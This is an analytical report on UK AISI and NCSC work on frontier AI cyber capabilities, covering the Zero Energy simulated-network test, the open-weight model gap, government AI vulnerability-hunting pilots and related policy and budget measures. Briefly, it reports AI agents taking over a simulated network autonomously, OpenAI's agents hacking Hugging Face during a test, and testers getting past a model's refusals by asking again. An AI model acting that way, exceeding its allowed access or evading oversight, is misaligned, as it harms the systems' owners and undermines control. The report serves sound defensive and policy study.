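Limiting internet exposure is sensible because an attacker has to get inside a network before doing what the models did. But this advice does not follow from Zero Energy alone. The models began with internal access, so the test provides little evidence of how much a smaller internet presence would have slowed them.

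### When open-weight models may catch up

The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level of cyber capability during 2027. KBY Technologies links this estimate to AISI's finding that open models trail closed ones. It gives the gap as four to six months, while AISI's published figure is four to seven months.

AISI's low and high estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones come from different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. The other open model in the study, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse on the simulated network than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then. AISI treats the simulated network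 results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the measured gap holds, an open model would match it between mid-March and mid-June 2027. The later date seems more plausible for attacks on whole networks, because open models lagged furthest there. The NCSC's "during 2027" covers this period and leaves another six months for delay.

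It is right to allow for error in the estimate. AISI warned that its measurement could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, and the Astra models have since gone further. The gap had also narrowed since 2025, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

An open model of this strength would remove one of the main limits on the Zero Energy result, which is that AISI had to arrange with OpenAI to test Astra without its safeguards. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a model whose parameters they have downloaded. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks in AISI's tests, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Price is also unlikely to be an obstacle, since a 100-million-token run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

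### The May 2025 forecast after Zero Energy

Zero Energy challenges the NCSC's May 2025 forecast that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely by 2027, especially its claim that skilled people would have to stay involved. The Astra models received a goal and worked out how to achieve it, including by devising new methods, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. Nobody guided the attack, although a skilled team had built the range and set up the models.

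The results fit the other parts of the forecast less well. Because of the configuration mistake, the attack was not clearly "end-to-end", and it ended when the model gained administrator control, before any theft or disruption. It is unclear whether the attack was "advanced", because the NCSC did not define the word. The models did original research, but they did not have to avoid detection, which is a large part of what skilled state hackers do.

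AISI's tests on simulated networks can show that taking over a network has become much less technically difficult, but they cannot show how often attackers will overcome the other obstacles to a real attack. Attackers also have to get hold of a capable model without effective safeguards, choose a victim, avoid being caught and turn their access into money or intelligence. They may also prefer simpler methods that already work.

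Evidence from real incidents was mixed in 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in the same period. No human attacker directed the intrusion, so it fits poorly with the NCSC's forecast, although it began as an accident in a test. By 22 September, there had been no general rise in attacks to match the improvement in models.

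Two months later, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Organisations in several sectors reported attackers using software that lets AI agents run hacking tools, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker would not already have.

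By December 2026, real attackers were automating ordinary attacks, but the more advanced automated attack had happened only on a simulated network. The NCSC's forecast could still prove correct on its own terms, but the probability it gave to such an attack now looks too low. The forecast assumed that skilled people would remain necessary, and in AISI's tests they were not needed once the attack had begun. The matter would be settled if an investigation found that a model had carried out a real break-in at a well-defended organisation from start to finish.

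## How AISI's findings reach government cyber defence and policy

In March 2026, shortly after AISI reported how far AI models could get through a simulated company network, the NCSC published a blog post on how defenders could use the same abilities. AISI helped to write it. The post, as AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes it, covers three uses:

- hardening systems, which means finding and fixing weaknesses before an attacker does
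- detecting and investigating intrusions
- responding to an attack automatically, for example by blocking traffic or cutting off a user's access

### The argument that defenders can keep an advantage

The NCSC argues that defenders can "shape the battlefield", according to an online summary of the post *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*. Defenders decide how to build a network, who can reach which parts of it and what activity to record, and an attacker has to work with whatever is there. Defenders can also openly share what they learn, and they need to notice an intruder only once, at any point in an attack. AI could add to these advantages by learning what normal activity looks like and connecting small signals from many different logs.

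The advantage shrinks if attackers adopt AI more effectively, if an organisation's basic security is weak, or if defenders install AI tools carelessly and give attackers another way in. The NCSC therefore put ordinary measures first: an accurate list of equipment, strong access controls, secure configuration and thorough logging. Logging matters because an AI tool cannot detect an intrusion from events that nobody recorded. Automated response is also risky, because mistakenly shutting something down could do more harm than the attack.

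Six months later, Dave Chismon, NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, was more cautious. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, he wrote that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. He quoted the security researcher Halvar Flake, who said that offensive problems are all technical and defensive problems are all political. An attacker mainly needs a working exploit and a way to avoid detection, and an AI agent can keep trying until it has both. A defender who wants to fix a hospital's booking system may have to persuade several people to let it go offline. Martin reported that Chismon expected AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defences struggled to keep up.

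The two posts are compatible. In March, the NCSC described an advantage that defenders could have, and in September Chismon explained why many would be slow to use it, though he still thought they could do a lot with AI agents. But the tools do not inherently favour defenders. By November, attackers were using AI hacking frameworks designed for authorised security testing, of which Martin names Artex as the most prominent.

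### The GC3 pilot

Government teams had already tried the first of the three uses, hardening, on their own software. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), which coordinates cyber defence across UK government bodies, ran the trial. GC3 was then a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT. GC3's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, which DSIT and the NCSC published on 12 June 2026, describes a month of weekly hackathons involving nine government organisations. The teams worked closely with AISI and NCSC specialists, using frontier models to search public government code for vulnerabilities.

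GC3 used AISI's work directly, citing its evaluations as evidence that models were getting better at cyber tasks very quickly. It also said that tests in artificial environments gave a limited understanding of real-world use. A high score in such tests does not show that a model can find flaws in working government services, or that anyone will fix them.

Public code, which attackers can read, was a practical place to start. The government encourages departments to publish new source code unless they have a good reason not to, and the code goes through extensive checks before publication. Teams could therefore send it to AI companies with little further review.

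GC3 gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools. One team ran conventional scanners, which look for known patterns of error, then had a model investigate the results and work out how an attacker could combine them. A department turned an audit of hundreds of services into five reusable sets of instructions for Anthropic's Claude models.

Another team passed each code repository through six AI agents in turn, called triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary. Each agent read and challenged the previous agent's work. In one case, an agent lowered the severity of a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism existed. A team member then checked every line, confirmed that the weakness was exposed and dealt with false positives.

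GC3 described one critical flaw in detail but did not say which team found it. The flaw was in the code of an important digital service, in an old workflow (a set of automatic tasks) on GitHub, a website where developers store and edit code. GitHub normally limits what happens when a stranger proposes a change, but those protections did not apply because this workflow started when someone posted a specially structured comment on an existing proposal. The workflow then copied text from the comment into its settings and executed that text.

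An outsider could have used this to run any code on the machine that handled the tasks. They might then have stolen the passwords and access tokens available to the workflow, approved their own changes or made themselves a trusted contributor. GC3 says that departments have fixed all the critical weaknesses in the pilot, which includes this one, and that it found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the findings.

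The pilot produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model use, or about £32 each. Some were weaknesses that departments already knew about and had protected against in other ways. GC3 did not publish how many were new, how many were critical or how many false positives people had to reject. The £13,000 excludes the cost of the staff who built the tools, checked the results and made the repairs.

### What GC3 learned about design, triage and repair

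The best results came from giving models small, well-defined tasks within a structured process. GC3 concluded that this mattered more than the choice of model. It said the pilot confirmed AISI's research, which had found that many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well if the task is well designed. This is encouraging for departments that cannot get the newest model, but attackers searching the same public code may not need it either.

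Agents produced possible findings much faster than people could verify them. A badly planned search wasted money on unimportant code and gave overworked security teams more to read, so teams had to choose their targets carefully and filter out weak findings before a person saw them.

Repairs then had to go through each department's normal process. GC3 thought AI could help with this too, but finding more flaws makes a service safer only if someone has time to fix them. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, was more optimistic in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*, saying the government was finding vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. The pilot supports his claim about the speed of discovery, but GC3 gave no figures for how long repairs took.

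GC3 planned a second phase with more departments, more models and code that is not public. Work on that code will probably be slower, because departments will have to decide what they are willing to send to an AI company.

### AISI's test on its own cloud systems

AISI ran a similar exercise on itself. For two weeks, its engineers and security staff used several frontier models to look for mistakes in the configuration of its research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud service. They worked on a separate copy with the same defences and no real data. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* compares three methods:

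| Method | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading source code | A coding agent reviewed the code for security problems | Most "high" and "critical" reports, many of them exaggerated or not exploitable |
| Autonomous probing | An agent started with a researcher's access and tried to reach forbidden data | Found a serious flaw |
| Probing with a person | A security researcher steered the model and approved each action | Found the same serious flaw |

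The flaw let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data without those users doing anything. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the route for less than £150, and the whole project cost less than £1,000 in model time. AISI has since fixed the flaw.

Reading source code was easy to set up, but it took the most human time of any method because only experienced engineers could tell which reports mattered. GC3's teams also searched source code, so AISI's experience is a reason to treat a large number of findings with caution. Probing a running system gave more conclusive results, but a department would need a safe copy of the system to probe.

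The exercise also qualifies GC3's conclusion about the choice of model. Every model AISI tried found something worth fixing, but the ones that linked several flaws into a working attack were the most capable. A near-frontier model may be good enough to scan code but still miss the kind of long attack route that AISI tests for in its simulated networks.

AISI also gained evidence about detection, which the Zero Energy test had left open. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to use other accounts' credentials. The NCSC's view that AI-led attacks would probably be detectable may therefore be right for organisations with good monitoring but wrong for those with only a basic product. This was one exercise on one platform, so it cannot show how common either outcome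 would be.

### Warnings to business in spring 2026

In April 2026, ministers sent business leaders an open letter about AI cyber threats. WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* gives the AISI evidence behind it: frontier models' capabilities, measured by the length of tasks they can complete, were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before.

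The government advised businesses to take the same steps they would against traditional threats. It said boards should follow its code of practice on cyber governance, and companies should obtain Cyber Essentials certification and use the NCSC's free Early Warning service. AISI's findings were a reason to act sooner, but the advice itself came from existing government guidance. The NCSC's response to Zero Energy in December followed the same pattern.

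At CYBERUK 2026, the government's cyber security conference, Security Minister Dan Jarvis asked leading AI companies to help build national cyber defences. The government also invited businesses to sign a Cyber Resilience Pledge and promised £90 million to strengthen the defences of small and medium-sized firms. To support his case, Jarvis cited an NCSC count of more than 200 nationally significant incidents in the previous year, over twice as many as the year before (UK Government, *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, 2026). That count covers serious attacks of all kinds, so it supports better security in general. AISI's tests provide the evidence that AI makes the need more urgent.

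### The October package and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government announced its next set of measures on 12 October 2026. AISI and the NCSC were among the four bodies that issued the announcement, and the measures draw on their work in different ways.

The plan to extend the use of frontier AI in government defence is the best supported, because it builds on two pilots that together helped to "identify and fix over a thousand potential cyber vulnerabilities". The Cabinet Office links to GC3's case study as evidence, but leaves out the word "potential" in its list of headline measures.

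This total covers both pilots, so it probably includes GC3's 407 findings. If it does, roughly 600 or more came from the other pilot, but the Cabinet Office did not explain what that pilot involved or give a separate count for it. "Fix" also goes further than GC3's statement in June that departments had repaired all the critical weaknesses and prioritised the rest by risk. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI Minister Kanishka Narayan later gave the BBC a third figure, 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the public sector. These could be the new flaws within the larger total, but the published figures do not show whether they are.

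The legal measures are much less definite. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The government said it would "explore" strengthening parts of the Bill and the rules around it to cover new risks from AI, including autonomous systems that evade human oversight. It also said it would look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. A near miss might be an agent that escapes its limits but is stopped before it does damage.

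Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, calls the legal changes "tweaks" despite the headline. That is a fair description of the government's published text, which set out no new duty. Cyber Minister Liz Lloyd spoke in October of "progressing" the Bill, so it was not yet law. The government said it would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out.

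The proposal could have been prompted by AISI's research on loss of human control over AI, or by an incident in July of the kind the government described, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The government did not attribute the proposal to a particular AISI result, and AISI was still testing the newest models when ministers announced the package. AISI and the NCSC's joint work on responding to agent incidents depends on both bodies' expertise, but it had only begun to produce emergency plans.

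### Budget money for cyber defence

Chancellor John Healey announced the cyber money on 24 October, four days before the Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists three measures that bear on AISI and cyber defence:

- an additional £120 million for AISI, for testing and research and to develop technical standards
- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to improve the country's defences
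- £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre, which will use AI tools to find vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and across the economy

Only the first of these is money for AISI. It covers all of AISI's work, and the Treasury did not say how much would go to cyber testing. A new NCSC centre in Manchester will train government specialists in cyber security and AI.

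The Cyber Shield began as an NCSC project and later became a Budget measure. In July, the NCSC set out a plan for AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The NCSC's reason was that attackers using AI could cut the time needed to study a target and find its vulnerabilities from weeks to minutes. AISI's tests and the GC3 pilot make the plan more credible, but they do not show that the Shield will work, because both relied on people to check the models' findings, and the hard part in government was getting repairs done.

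Stan points out that the Treasury did not say when departments would use the new tools or how far the tools would act without human oversight. Oversight matters because of the danger the NCSC had described in March. An agent that makes a mistake while searching for flaws may waste a few hours of an engineer's time, but one that makes a mistake while changing the settings of a water company's network could interrupt the supply. The £60 million includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cyber companies. The government will also study whether to set up a regulatory sandbox, where such tools could be tried under supervision.

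The NERV Centre resembles the GC3 pilot on a national scale, and the Treasury described the centre's job as identifying vulnerabilities. GC3's experience suggests that the centre could quickly find more vulnerabilities than operators can handle. A department can order its own staff to make a repair, but a private company with old equipment might have neither the money nor the engineers to fix the flaws reported to it.

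Recent events also strengthened the case for spending. The week before the announcement, flaws known as PHP2Shell had forced government websites across Europe offline. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "a stark reminder" of the weaknesses that AI exposes and said, "we need to padlock our systems". Because there were so many reasons to spend, the timing alone does not show that AISI's results led to the Cyber Shield or the NERV Centre.

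### Voluntary cooperation and legal powers

Most of these measures let AI developers decide how much to cooperate. AISI still tests closed models by agreement, and none of the four headline measures of 12 October would give it a legal right of access. The possible changes to the Bill concern the protection of essential services. The government could learn more about what goes wrong through new reporting duties on hospitals and utilities, but these duties would not let AISI examine a model before its release.

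Onwurah's committee had asked the government in July whether voluntary commitments were enough. They may not be, because a company has more reason to delay a test when it expects a bad result or is racing a competitor to release a model, which is when testing matters most. Companies can also withdraw from an agreement that embarrasses them.

On 12 October, Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not rely on law alone. His example was the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. He argued that legislation has to be accompanied by expertise, and he presented AISI's technical staff as part of that expertise.

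The comparison supports his point about expertise, but it also helps his critics, because the factory inspectors had laws to enforce and AISI has none. On the same day, Narayan told AI companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he did not name a penalty for releasing one anyway.

Narayan's other argument is harder to answer. Developers in many countries publish capable models openly, so a British law could not keep those models away from attackers. He said the government would make AI a central focus of its G20 presidency in 2027 and wanted AISI to play a significant role in shaping technical standards. Standards could give AISI influence over developers outside the reach of British law, but only if other governments and companies adopt them.

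A legal right of access would still have some value. Testing a closed model early gives the NCSC time to warn organisations, and those organisations time to install updates, before open models catch up. If a developer refused to let AISI test its model, defenders could lose much of that time.
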